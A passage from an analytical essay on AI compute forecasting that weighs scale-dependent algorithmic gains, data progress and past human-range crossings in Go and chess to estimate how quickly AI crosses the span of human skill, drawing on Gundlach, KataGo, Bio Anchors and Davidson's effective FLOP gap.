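Gundlach and colleagues started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach.

| Innovation | What the component does | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.87 times |
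| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | less than 1.05 times |

These savings don't multiply. If they did, reverting four components together (all but the optimizer, AdamW) would have raised the compute requirement 3.55-fold, but it rose only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping one component at a time can exaggerate how much each contributed, so multiplying published gains from a list of innovations will probably overestimate a.

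Drawing on other studies, the researchers also credited a factor of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They left better tokenizers and better data out of their totals because the evidence was too uncertain.

### Savings that grow with the training run

Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

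transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

C is training compute in FLOP. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows and its advantage widens. A transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, a transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and an LSTM needs 29 times as much.

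The smaller innovations behaved as expected if the two growth rates add. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and the choice of optimizer made little difference to the exponent.

The second scale-dependent gain came from the switch to the Chinchilla law. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule put most additional compute into parameters, whereas the Chinchilla law increases parameters and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the compute saved by the switch, without training any models. The saving is below tenfold over much of the range developers use, but at very large scales it grows slightly faster than the square root of compute.

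They then extrapolated both gains to the size of notable models in 2023. The total came to 3,360-fold, of which the transformer contributed 352 and the Chinchilla law 3.7. Together these two account for 88% of the total in OOMs. These figures come from a later revision of the study, but most commentary uses the first version:

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's saving at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
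| Transformer's saving at a loss of 4.4 | 26 times | 29 times |
| Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930-fold | 3,360-fold |
| Average gain a year | 2.23 times | 2.1 times |
| Reference crossing | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |

The first version also extended the calculation to 2025, when its trend for notable models reaches about 10²³ FLOP, and got a 21,400-fold gain.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

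In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the study extrapolates from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, to conclusions about 10²³. That gap is at least five OOMs, and the tendency of savings to grow with scale may change across it. Even the factor of 29 seems to require some extrapolation. An LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, but the largest one in the revised study used only about 10¹⁷, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

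Small errors in the slopes greatly change the total when it is extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider, the total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The yearly growth rate varies much less, from 1.8 to 2.6 times, so the reference crossing takes 2.2 years at the low rate and 1.9 years at the high rate.

A more serious worry is that the LSTMs may have been poorly tuned. Developers have spent years learning to scale transformers, but there is little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes, but they cite earlier studies in which the choice of architecture or optimizer hardly affected the exponent.

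Other evidence suggests that the experiments understate the role of scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that their largest supposedly constant gain, the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, may also grow with compute. It cites one study that estimates a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the saving, but in both it increases with scale.

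### If compute growth slows

The two fitted curves show how compute growth can look like algorithmic progress. The LSTM compute needed to match a transformer rises as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or 1.39, so each additional OOM of transformer compute is equivalent to 1.39 additional OOMs of LSTM compute. If developers train ever larger transformers without improving the algorithm, and physical compute grows by 0.65 OOM a year, the equivalent LSTM compute grows by 0.91 OOM a year. Someone who measures progress against LSTMs would attribute the extra 0.25 OOM to algorithms and report that they improve by a factor of 1.8 a year.

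The sum c + a can still describe past growth correctly, but it goes wrong when a forecaster changes c and leaves a alone. Forethought estimates this effect from the first version of the study. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithms would have gained only 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, compared with 21,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months rather than every 7. Measured in OOMs, that removes about half of the progress. Most of the remaining 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, a single invention that developers can't make again.

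The table applies this to the reference width of 2 OOMs. In every column, algorithms improve 2.1x a year while physical compute grows 4.5x a year. The columns differ in how much of the algorithmic improvement depends on compute growth.

| Physical growth a year | None of it depends on compute | Half does | All of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 3.5 times | 2.3 years | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |
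| 2 times | 3.2 years | 3.7 years | 4.5 years |
| No growth | 6.2 years | 12.5 years | never |

The dependence barely matters for a modest slowdown, such as to the 3.5 times a year that Redwood Research expects, but it matters a great deal if training runs stop growing. The forecast of 2.0 or 2.1 years therefore applies only if training runs keep growing.

However, scale-dependent gains probably can't explain most of the progress since GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4 with less than three times the training compute. On the fitted curves, tripling compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over an LSTM by only about 1.5. Epoch AI makes a similar objection and thinks better data is more likely to explain the recent gains.

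Future algorithmic progress at constant compute may also be faster than the historical estimate. Forethought suggests that larger runs make new kinds of innovation worthwhile, so there may be more to discover at 10²⁷ FLOP than there was at 10¹⁸.

### The width depends on the reference algorithm

If two algorithms have different slopes, a compute width also depends on which algorithm you measure it with. David Schneider-Joseph raised this problem in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, his review of Davidson's model of AI takeoff. Davidson multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, but Schneider-Joseph thinks it would be more accurate to raise physical compute to a power that increases as algorithms improve.

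His evidence comes from Droppo and Elibol (2021), who studied acoustic models, which process speech. He gives their exponents as 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, with the two lines crossing at a training compute of 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Above that point, a transformer and an LSTM have the same loss when

LSTM compute / (3.5 × 10¹⁸) = (transformer compute / (3.5 × 10¹⁸))^1.18

The power is 0.197 / 0.167, or about 1.18. A width of 2 OOMs for transformers is therefore about 2.4 OOMs for LSTMs. Over the 12 OOMs between 10²⁴ FLOP and 10³⁶ FLOP, which Schneider-Joseph takes as the requirement for human-level AI, the difference between the two architectures compounds to a factor of about 150.

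Gundlach and colleagues also find that transformers gain more than LSTMs from added compute in text, and the difference is larger than in speech. With their exponents, 2 OOMs of transformer compute correspond to 2.8 OOMs of LSTM compute. Their transformers are ahead even at 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the speech results favor LSTMs. Because both the power and the crossing point differ between text and speech, neither carries over safely to a new skill.

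The crossing time doesn't depend on the reference algorithm as long as the width and the growth rate use the same one. Suppose developers scale up transformers without any further innovation. Dividing the transformer width by the transformer growth rate gives 2 / 0.65 = 3.1 years. Using LSTMs as the reference, with the text exponents, gives 2.8 / 0.91, also 3.1 years. Dividing the transformer width by the LSTM growth rate would wrongly give 2.2 years.

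This error is easy to make because forecasters take the rate a from studies that go back to LSTMs and often take the width from modern transformers. In the first version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated one series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Its efficiency grew by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but did not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

For a width measured with early transformers, the matching gain excludes the 352-fold step from LSTMs. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves a factor of about 9.5 over the six years from 2017 to 2023, or 1.5 times a year, and the reference crossing then takes 2.4 years. This seems the better figure for a language skill with a width measured that way, although it omits better data and post-training.

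### Which gains belong in the algorithmic rate

*Algorithmic progress* covers several kinds of improvement, some of which can't be expressed as a compounding factor. Steven Byrnes distinguishes five kinds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The last column of the table applies the definitions used here.

| Kind of improvement | Byrnes's estimate | Belongs in a? |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods, such as the architecture and optimizer | less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer and its correct tuning | yes |
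| Methods for handling longer texts | important, but he has no figure | only where they save training compute |
| Optimizations for particular hardware and training setups | 3- to 20-fold, depending on the starting point, with a ceiling | mostly no |
| Better data, including distillation | important, but he has no overall figure | yes |
| New kinds of training and use, such as learning from human ratings or long reasoning | not really a matter of efficiency | only where they save training compute |

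The hardware optimizations are the easiest to count twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company's chips run at 60% of their top speed. The company buys more chips, which are hard to connect, and utilization drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the chips are now performing more FLOP, and physical training compute already includes those FLOP.

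Byrnes suspects that this partly explains a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would compound to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible. Some commenters pointed out that the rate could have been lower in earlier years, but he doesn't think this makes the guess plausible. He says he wrote the post quickly and isn't an expert, so his estimates are better evidence about the categories than about the rates.

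Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI scaling, has made the related objection that many algorithmic gains apply only around the time they are made. For example, an optimization for one generation of chips may be useless on the next. Multiplying the gains of successive years would then exaggerate how much better today's methods are than those of ten years ago. This matters less for a forecast of a two-year crossing, which needs only the gains of those two years. But a forecaster who derives the yearly rate from a long product of such gains will still overestimate it.

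Byrnes tests his categories on nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests a plausible split of this fall into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from optimizations, 5 from learning methods and 8 from better data. Only the last two clearly reduce the FLOP required. Their combined factor is 40, or 1.7 per year, which gives a reference crossing of 2.3 years.

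### How much is better data

Better data is the largest algorithmic factor in that split, and Beren Millidge argues that it is the main one in general. According to the forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, he considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. His evidence, as Epoch AI summarizes it, is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well, and that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

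*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tests this claim directly. The experimenters chose a public training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from a far larger crawl. The experimenters trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

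At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data saved a factor of 12 in compute over the period, and newer recipes saved a factor of 3.7. These equal annual gains of 1.51 times for data and 1.24 times for recipes. The recipe rate is close to Byrnes's estimate of about 30% a year for core learning methods, and both rates are far below 3 times a year.

The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but the 2025 recipe and data together improved on those of 2019 by only about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year. The ablations show the same pattern. At 1.57 times a year, the reference crossing takes 2.4 years.

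This supports Millidge for small models and simple tests. The result depends on the benchmarks, whose questions mostly resemble ordinary web text. Models trained on The Pile, a later collection with many scientific papers and a lot of code, did worse on them than models trained on OpenWebText. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data, expert-written data and all of post-training, so 1.57 is probably too low for current models.

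Counting data as part of a leaves the formula unchanged but affects what a forecaster can expect of a. Better data can help without a larger training run, so this part of a depends less on c than the transformer's growing advantage does. The benefit of better data may even shrink with scale. The experimenters suspect that large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helps small training runs but hurts sufficiently large ones.

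The supply of data could also limit the rate. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selected from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can improve the data only so far. For a skill with little written material, developers would have to pay people to produce examples or find a way to generate them.

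## Past crossings in Go and chess

A program learning a board game can make its own examples by playing against itself, so it doesn't run short of them. Go and chess also have rating scales that cover both people and machines, and AI has already passed the best humans at both games. We can therefore convert the compute width of the human range into years and compare the result with how long AI took to cross it.

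For Go, the conversion gives one to four years, but programs actually took more than thirty to get from beginner to superhuman play. This mismatch doesn't help much in choosing between physical and effective compute, because for most of those decades the strength of Go programs didn't come from large training runs.

### The width of the human range in Go

Elo ratings turn the results of games into distances. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player should win this fraction of their games:

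1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that his program KataGo won 239 of 400 games against Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a lead of 69 points. Davidson's range of 2,800 points is too wide to measure in a single match, since the weaker player would win about one game in ten million. Ratings that far apart depend on a chain of matches between players closer in strength.

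Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the best human at 3,800, which places the intermediate amateur at 1,000. His shorter range starts at 2,400, a little below the lowest professional ratings of about 2,700. The 3,800 figure is fairly close to the World Economic Forum's (2017) rating of about 3,700 for Ke Jie, the strongest player at the time.

The other input is the 300 to 700 points that each doubling of training compute adds. Davidson took this figure from charts in DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. With these inputs, the full range is 1.2 to 2.8 OOMs wide before rounding.

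Two published ratings of AlphaGo Zero allow a rough check of Davidson's range. According to the World Economic Forum, the program passed 4,000 after three days of training, and an expanded version reached almost 5,200 after 40 days. If the longer run used at least as much hardware, it took at least 13 times as much compute, or 3.7 doublings. The gain was therefore at most about 320 points per doubling, near the bottom of the range. However, both ratings are above the best human's, and a doubling may add more at lower levels.

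A rival estimate, from an online discussion, measures the range in stones, the free moves a weaker player needs for an even game. It estimates a gap of about ten stones between an unusually bad player and the best one, assuming both have trained extensively. Around AlphaZero's strength, doubling the model's size adds about one stone of strength, so a gain of ten stones requires a model about 1,000 times as large.

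Training compute depends on the number of training games as well as model size. If the larger model learned from the same number of games, its training compute would also rise 1,000-fold, or 3 OOMs, close to Davidson's upper figure. If the number of games had to grow in proportion to the model, the width would be 6 OOMs. At the reference rates, 6 OOMs would take 9.2 years of physical compute growth (0.65 OOM a year) or 5.3 years of effective compute growth (1.13 OOMs a year).

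Davidson's widths give shorter times:

| Range | Width | Physical compute only | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate amateur to best human | 1.2 to 2.8 OOMs | 1.8 to 4.3 years | 1.1 to 2.5 years |
| Just below professional to best human | 0.6 to 1.4 OOMs | 0.9 to 2.2 years | 0.5 to 1.2 years |

Davidson's estimate roughly holds the algorithm fixed, so the right-hand column is the one to compare it with, provided that a factor of 3 a year is a fair rate of algorithmic progress for Go.

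### What happened in Go

AI Impacts dates beginner-level play to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017. Both of Davidson's ranges start well above a beginner, so a fair comparison needs a later starting date.

By 2011 the Go program Zen had reached amateur 5 dan, better than the vast majority of hobbyists. Programs then stayed around the level of the strongest amateurs until 2015, when AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. If Davidson's shorter range begins roughly at Zen's level, crossing it took about five years, more than twice the longest time in the table for that range.

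The formula was unlikely to fit those five years. Go programs before AlphaGo typically judged a position by playing fast, random games from it and counting the wins. Faster computers let them play more of these games before each move, which used more compute for playing rather than for training. AlphaGo introduced large trained networks to the top level of Go, so a width in training compute can apply only to the last part of the crossing.

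That part went very quickly. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, show approximate ratings for each version:

| Program | Approximate Elo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,900 | An earlier program by other developers |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,100 | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,700 | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,800 | Beat Ke Jie, May 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | over 5,000 | Beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |

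AlphaGo gained about 600 Elo points in the five months between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. At 300 to 700 points per doubling of compute, that gain corresponds to 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude of compute. An increase of that size would take 5 to 11 months at the physical growth rate and 3 to 6 months at the effective rate, so five months is compatible with both.

Even a clearer match would mean little, because AlphaGo's compute didn't follow the general trend. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gives a growth rate of about 0.5 OOM a year for record-setting models between 2016 and 2022, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. At that rate, the 13-fold increase between AlphaGo Zero's two runs would take more than two years, but DeepMind made it within a single research project.

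A company can quickly multiply the compute spent on a skill that has so far received little investment. Go had used only a tiny share of the world's computing power, so DeepMind could raise the compute budget many times over without waiting for better chips. The same jump is much harder for a skill that already takes up most of the largest training runs, so the general growth rate is a better guide in that case.

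The self-play programs also show that a crossing can take only days when compute isn't scarce. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in three days. KataGo reached roughly professional strength in about two days, on fewer than 30 GPUs. A single run passes every human level on the way up, so the crossing time in the formula is the time between when developers have enough compute to train a weak program and when they have enough to train a strong one. In Go, they had enough for a strong one by 2017.

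### KataGo and the algorithmic rate for Go

The rate of 3x a year used for Go comes from language models, and even for those, estimates range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, according to Epoch AI. KataGo provides evidence from Go itself.

ELF OpenGo, which reproduced DeepMind's self-play method, trained for about two weeks on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is less by a factor of about 50. Wu, KataGo's developer, also compared the two by the amount of network calculation used in self-play, which roughly removes differences in hardware and engineering, and again found a factor of about 50. KataGo needed at least 10 times less compute than Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained for several years.

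This is catch-up progress, because ELF had already shown that the level could be reached. Fast catch-up in language models comes partly from learning from stronger models, but KataGo started from random play and used no outside games, so none of its compute saving came from learning from a stronger program.

Wu then removed one component at a time from KataGo and trained each version for about two days:

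| Component | What it does | Elo lost without it | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | Searches thoroughly on a quarter of the turns and quickly on the rest, which produces more games | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration and pruning | Tries unusual moves, then keeps the bad ones out of the training targets | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Lets each part of the network take account of the whole board | 176 | 1.60 times |
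| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gives the network more to learn from each position | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | Gives more detailed feedback than a win or a loss | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Point out features such as capture tactics | 161 | 1.55 times |

The savings multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu attributes some of the remainder to differences in infrastructure and implementation. He also suspects that 9.1 is too low, because global pooling, forced exploration and predicting the opponent's reply had little effect early in the run but helped more as training went on. These gains resemble the scale-dependent ones in language models, and a two-day experiment can't show how large they become after 19 days. But multiplying savings measured one at a time can exaggerate their joint effect, as Gundlach and colleagues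 found with transformers.

The yearly rate depends on how long the improvement took. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and AlphaZero, the program that ELF reproduced, came after it. The latest version of Wu's paper dates from November 2020, so the interval was about three years at most. A factor of 50 over three years is a factor of 3.7 a year, and a factor of 9.1 is a factor of 2.1 a year. Both rates would be higher if the work took less time. At these rates, the full Go range takes 1.0 to 2.9 years, compared with 1.1 to 2.5 years at the language-model rate.

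The agreement is probably a coincidence. Much of the progress in language models comes from better text, and a program that generates its own games has no equivalent supply of data to improve. Conversely, the last two components in the table, which account for a factor of about 2.6 out of the 9.1, depend on the rules of Go. Predicting who owns a point on the board, for example, has no direct use in a language model.

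Gains may not carry over even from one board game to another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took several ideas from KataGo but warns that their value depends on the game. Mixing long and short searches helps in Go partly because it completes more long games, and chess may need a different split of compute.

Progress in a single game is also uneven. KataGo's 50-fold reduction in compute is 1.7 OOMs, which is more than Davidson's low estimate of the width of the human range and over half of his high estimate. When one project can make that much difference, an average yearly rate is a poor guide to a crossing that lasts only a year or two. Language models have far more developers, so their average rate should be steadier.

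Wu's experiments are another check on Davidson's width. Global pooling, for example, added 176 Elo, as much as 1.60 times the compute would, which implies about 260 points per doubling of compute. The six components together imply 165 to 265 points per doubling, less than Davidson's 300 to 700. These runs ended near professional strength, so they are most relevant to his shorter range. With Wu's figures, that range is 1.6 to 2.6 OOMs wide instead of 0.6 to 1.4, and takes 2.4 to 3.9 years to cross at the growth rate of physical compute, or 1.4 to 2.3 years at that of effective compute.

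The slope could differ between programs, and Wu calls his factors approximate. Still, switching programs changes the answer about as much as switching divisors does.

KataGo has since become much stronger by using more physical compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's latest networks took over 15,000 V100 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the run that beat ELF, a 29-fold increase (1.5 OOMs). The paper also reports that opponents trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses beat it. Elo treats strength as a single number, so a very high rating doesn't rule out losing to an unusual opponent.

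### Chess and compute used during play

Chess programs took even longer than Go programs to cross the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years from beginner to superhuman level. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest on record, so programs gained about 42 points a year on average. The top of that range can shift, because the best players now learn from chess programs and probably play better as a result.

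For most of the history of computer chess, there is no compute width of the kind used for Go. In a classical chess engine, people write the rules for judging a position, and the engine searches through possible moves and replies. Faster hardware lets it search more positions in the same time, so its strength depends on FLOP per move, while the FLOP used to train it may be close to zero.

One could still define a width for chess as the number of OOMs of playing compute that separate a beginner's strength from a champion's. Converting it to years would mean dividing it by the growth rate of the computers on which people run chess engines, plus the rate of improvement in search and in judging positions. Dividing by 0.65 OOM a year would be a mistake, because that is the growth rate of companies' largest training runs.

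The compute used to play can fall while training compute rises. In DeepMind's comparison of AlphaGo versions, AlphaGo Fan played on 176 GPUs, AlphaGo Lee on 48 of Google's TPU chips, and AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero on 4 TPUs each. Strength rose by about 2,000 Elo points across these versions. Silver and Hassabis credit the greater efficiency first to better hardware and later to better algorithms.

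Chess does offer a simple way to separate hardware from software. An experimenter can run an old engine on a new computer and a new engine on an old computer, then compare all four combinations. Here is how the arithmetic works, with made-up ratings:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| New engine | 2,900 | 3,600 |

The total gain is 1,200 points. If the computer is upgraded first, it adds 600 points and the engine adds another 600, so software accounts for half of the gain. If the engine is upgraded first, it adds 500 points and the computer adds 700, so software's share falls to 42%. The order matters because the new engine makes better use of the faster computer.

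The same problem arises in training when the gain from a better algorithm depends on scale, since there is then no single correct way to divide progress between compute and algorithms. The test is easier to run in chess, because old engines still work and comparing them only requires playing games. For training, it would require running old and new algorithms at both small and large compute budgets.

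AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, later brought training compute into chess by using the same general self-play method for Go, chess and shogi. But chess programs had long been superhuman by then. The World Economic Forum put the best program's rating at about 3,400 in 2017, against about 2,800 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human. A compute width from self-play chess could show how much training it takes to cross the human range, but not how long the historical crossing should have taken.

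### Decades in other narrow skills

AI has also crossed the human range slowly in skills other than Go and chess. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that AI typically took "on the order of decades" to go from low to top human performance in the narrow skills it examined. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) adds a video game, and AI Impacts (2020) also lists image classification, where the crossing was much quicker.

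| Skill | Start and end of the crossing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | about 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| Jeopardy | Lower champion level to above the world champion | 2 to 3 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human to trained human | 3 years |

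The two short times, for Jeopardy and ImageNet, are measured between endpoints that are close together. A Jeopardy champion is already an exceptional player, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the full human range in that quiz would have taken at least a decade. In ImageNet, the people at the two endpoints differ mainly in whether they have practised with the categories they sort pictures into.

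The Go and chess records are evidence against the idea that the human range is so narrow that AI will pass through it almost at once. The argument for that idea is that a weak thinker and a genius have nearly the same brain, so the engineering needed to get from one to the other might be small. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* contrasts this argument with the gradual rise of chess programs over about fifty years. Go programs also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo's large leap.

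The records can't show whether to use physical or effective compute, because they give the number of years each crossing took but not its width in compute. Multiplying those years by today's growth rates gives absurd widths. At 0.65 OOM a year, chess would be 32 OOMs wide and Go about 20, compared with Davidson's 1 to 3 for Go. Most of the programs improved through faster hardware during play and better hand-written methods, and for much of the time only small groups worked on them.

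AI Impacts is cautious about applying its findings to the future, because most of its best-documented cases are board games and crossings elsewhere may be quicker. It also warns that past crossing times are less informative if machines improve in a substantially different way, and the change from hand-written engines to large training runs is such a difference. The ImageNet crossing is closer to current practice because it came after trained neural networks had become the standard approach to the test. It took three years, which is within the range that compute widths suggest, but without a compute width for that skill, the result is consistent with dividing by either physical or effective compute growth.

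## How forecasting models have chosen the growth rate

Forecasters have had to pick a growth rate, although the records of past crossings can't show which one to use. The best-known forecasts based on training compute all divide by the growth rate of effective compute. They differ mainly in their inputs, and their estimates of algorithmic progress have risen from a factor of about 1.3 per year in 2020 to more than 6 in 2025.

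### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much compute it would take to train AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. She bases the estimates on comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, and then projects how quickly training runs will grow to that size.

Davidson restates her projection in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms each grow at about 28% a year, which means that each doubles about every 2.5 years. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 84% a year, or 0.36 OOM. Once a training run costs 1% of US GDP, spending grows at only 3% a year. Davidson applies these rates to a gap of 4 OOMs, and it is easy to repeat his calculation without the algorithmic term:

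| Period | Growth in effective compute | Time for 4 OOMs | Time without algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before spending reaches the limit | 0.36 OOM a year | 11 years | 16 years |
| Afterwards | 0.26 OOM a year | 15 years | 30 years |

Leaving out algorithmic progress adds five years to the estimate at the early growth rates and doubles it at the later ones, when algorithms supply almost half of the growth.

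Cotra started mainly from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and lengthened the halving time to two to three years. She gave two reasons, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Researchers could optimize directly for narrow benchmarks like AlexNet's, but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her arguments were reasonable, but she had no data on how large the adjustment should be, and she wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Without the adjustment, 4 OOMs would take 8.5 years instead of 11.

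A 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten calls this rate the forecast's main error. Cotra assumed growth of about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI suggested 200%, a tripling each year. The essay attributes the error to the easy AlexNet target, but that can explain only part of it, because Erdil and Besiroglu found fast progress even at about that level of accuracy.

Cotra's forecast of physical compute growth was also too low, at least on the rates that Davidson lists. Those rates imply growth of 1.75 times a year, compared with 3.6 times in the Epoch AI figures that the essay uses. The shortfall is 0.31 OOMs a year, nearly as large as the 0.36 for algorithms. Longer training runs, which Cotra left out, explain part of the shortfall in physical compute. The essay describes her forecasts of spending and hardware prices as close, so it may use different figures from Davidson's.

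### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's own forecast uses the compute width of human work as a whole, which he calls the effective FLOP gap. It runs from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. AI counts as able to perform a task if organisations could profitably make the changes needed for it to do so within a year. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could bring AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

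He measures both the gap and the speed in 2020-FLOP because he builds on Cotra's estimates of the compute that training would take with 2020 algorithms. He therefore holds algorithms fixed when measuring the gap and counts all algorithmic progress in the speed.

His best guess of 4 OOMs combines several kinds of evidence that disagree:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Improvement with compute within one domain | about 5 OOMs |
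| Differences in compute between domains | about 5 OOMs, possibly 8 |
| Some tasks need much longer training episodes than others | more than 5 OOMs |
| Brain size and ability across animals | about 3 OOMs |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | a smaller gap |

The IQ estimate is the closest of these to a human skill range. Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Making a model ten times larger takes about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Under the Chinchilla law, a model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much training compute, so this range is 2 OOMs wide. Applying the brain estimate to AI models is very speculative, and Davidson notes that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which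 a person with an IQ of 45 can't do.

Differences between domains suggest a larger gap. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took roughly 4 orders of magnitude more compute to train. If some valuable work needs training like AlphaStar's, AI could do the easier work long before it could do the rest.

Davidson's simple result of 8 years uses an average speed of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, of which algorithms contribute 0.13 OOM, or 31% a year. He gets the 31% by assuming that cumulative spending on software research grows at 25% a year and that each doubling of it yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Without algorithmic progress, the crossing would take about 11 years.

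The 1.25 depends on how fast algorithms improved in the past. Davidson follows Cotra in assuming a doubling every 2.5 years, which he calls conservative because most measurements in particular domains give one to two years. But when he discusses what happens after AI can do all cognitive tasks, he says that software is already doubling about once a year. Using that rate throughout would shorten his 8 years to 6. These constant-rate figures omit the acceleration from AI doing AI research, which he adds in his full model.

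### Why the gap is not the width of one skill

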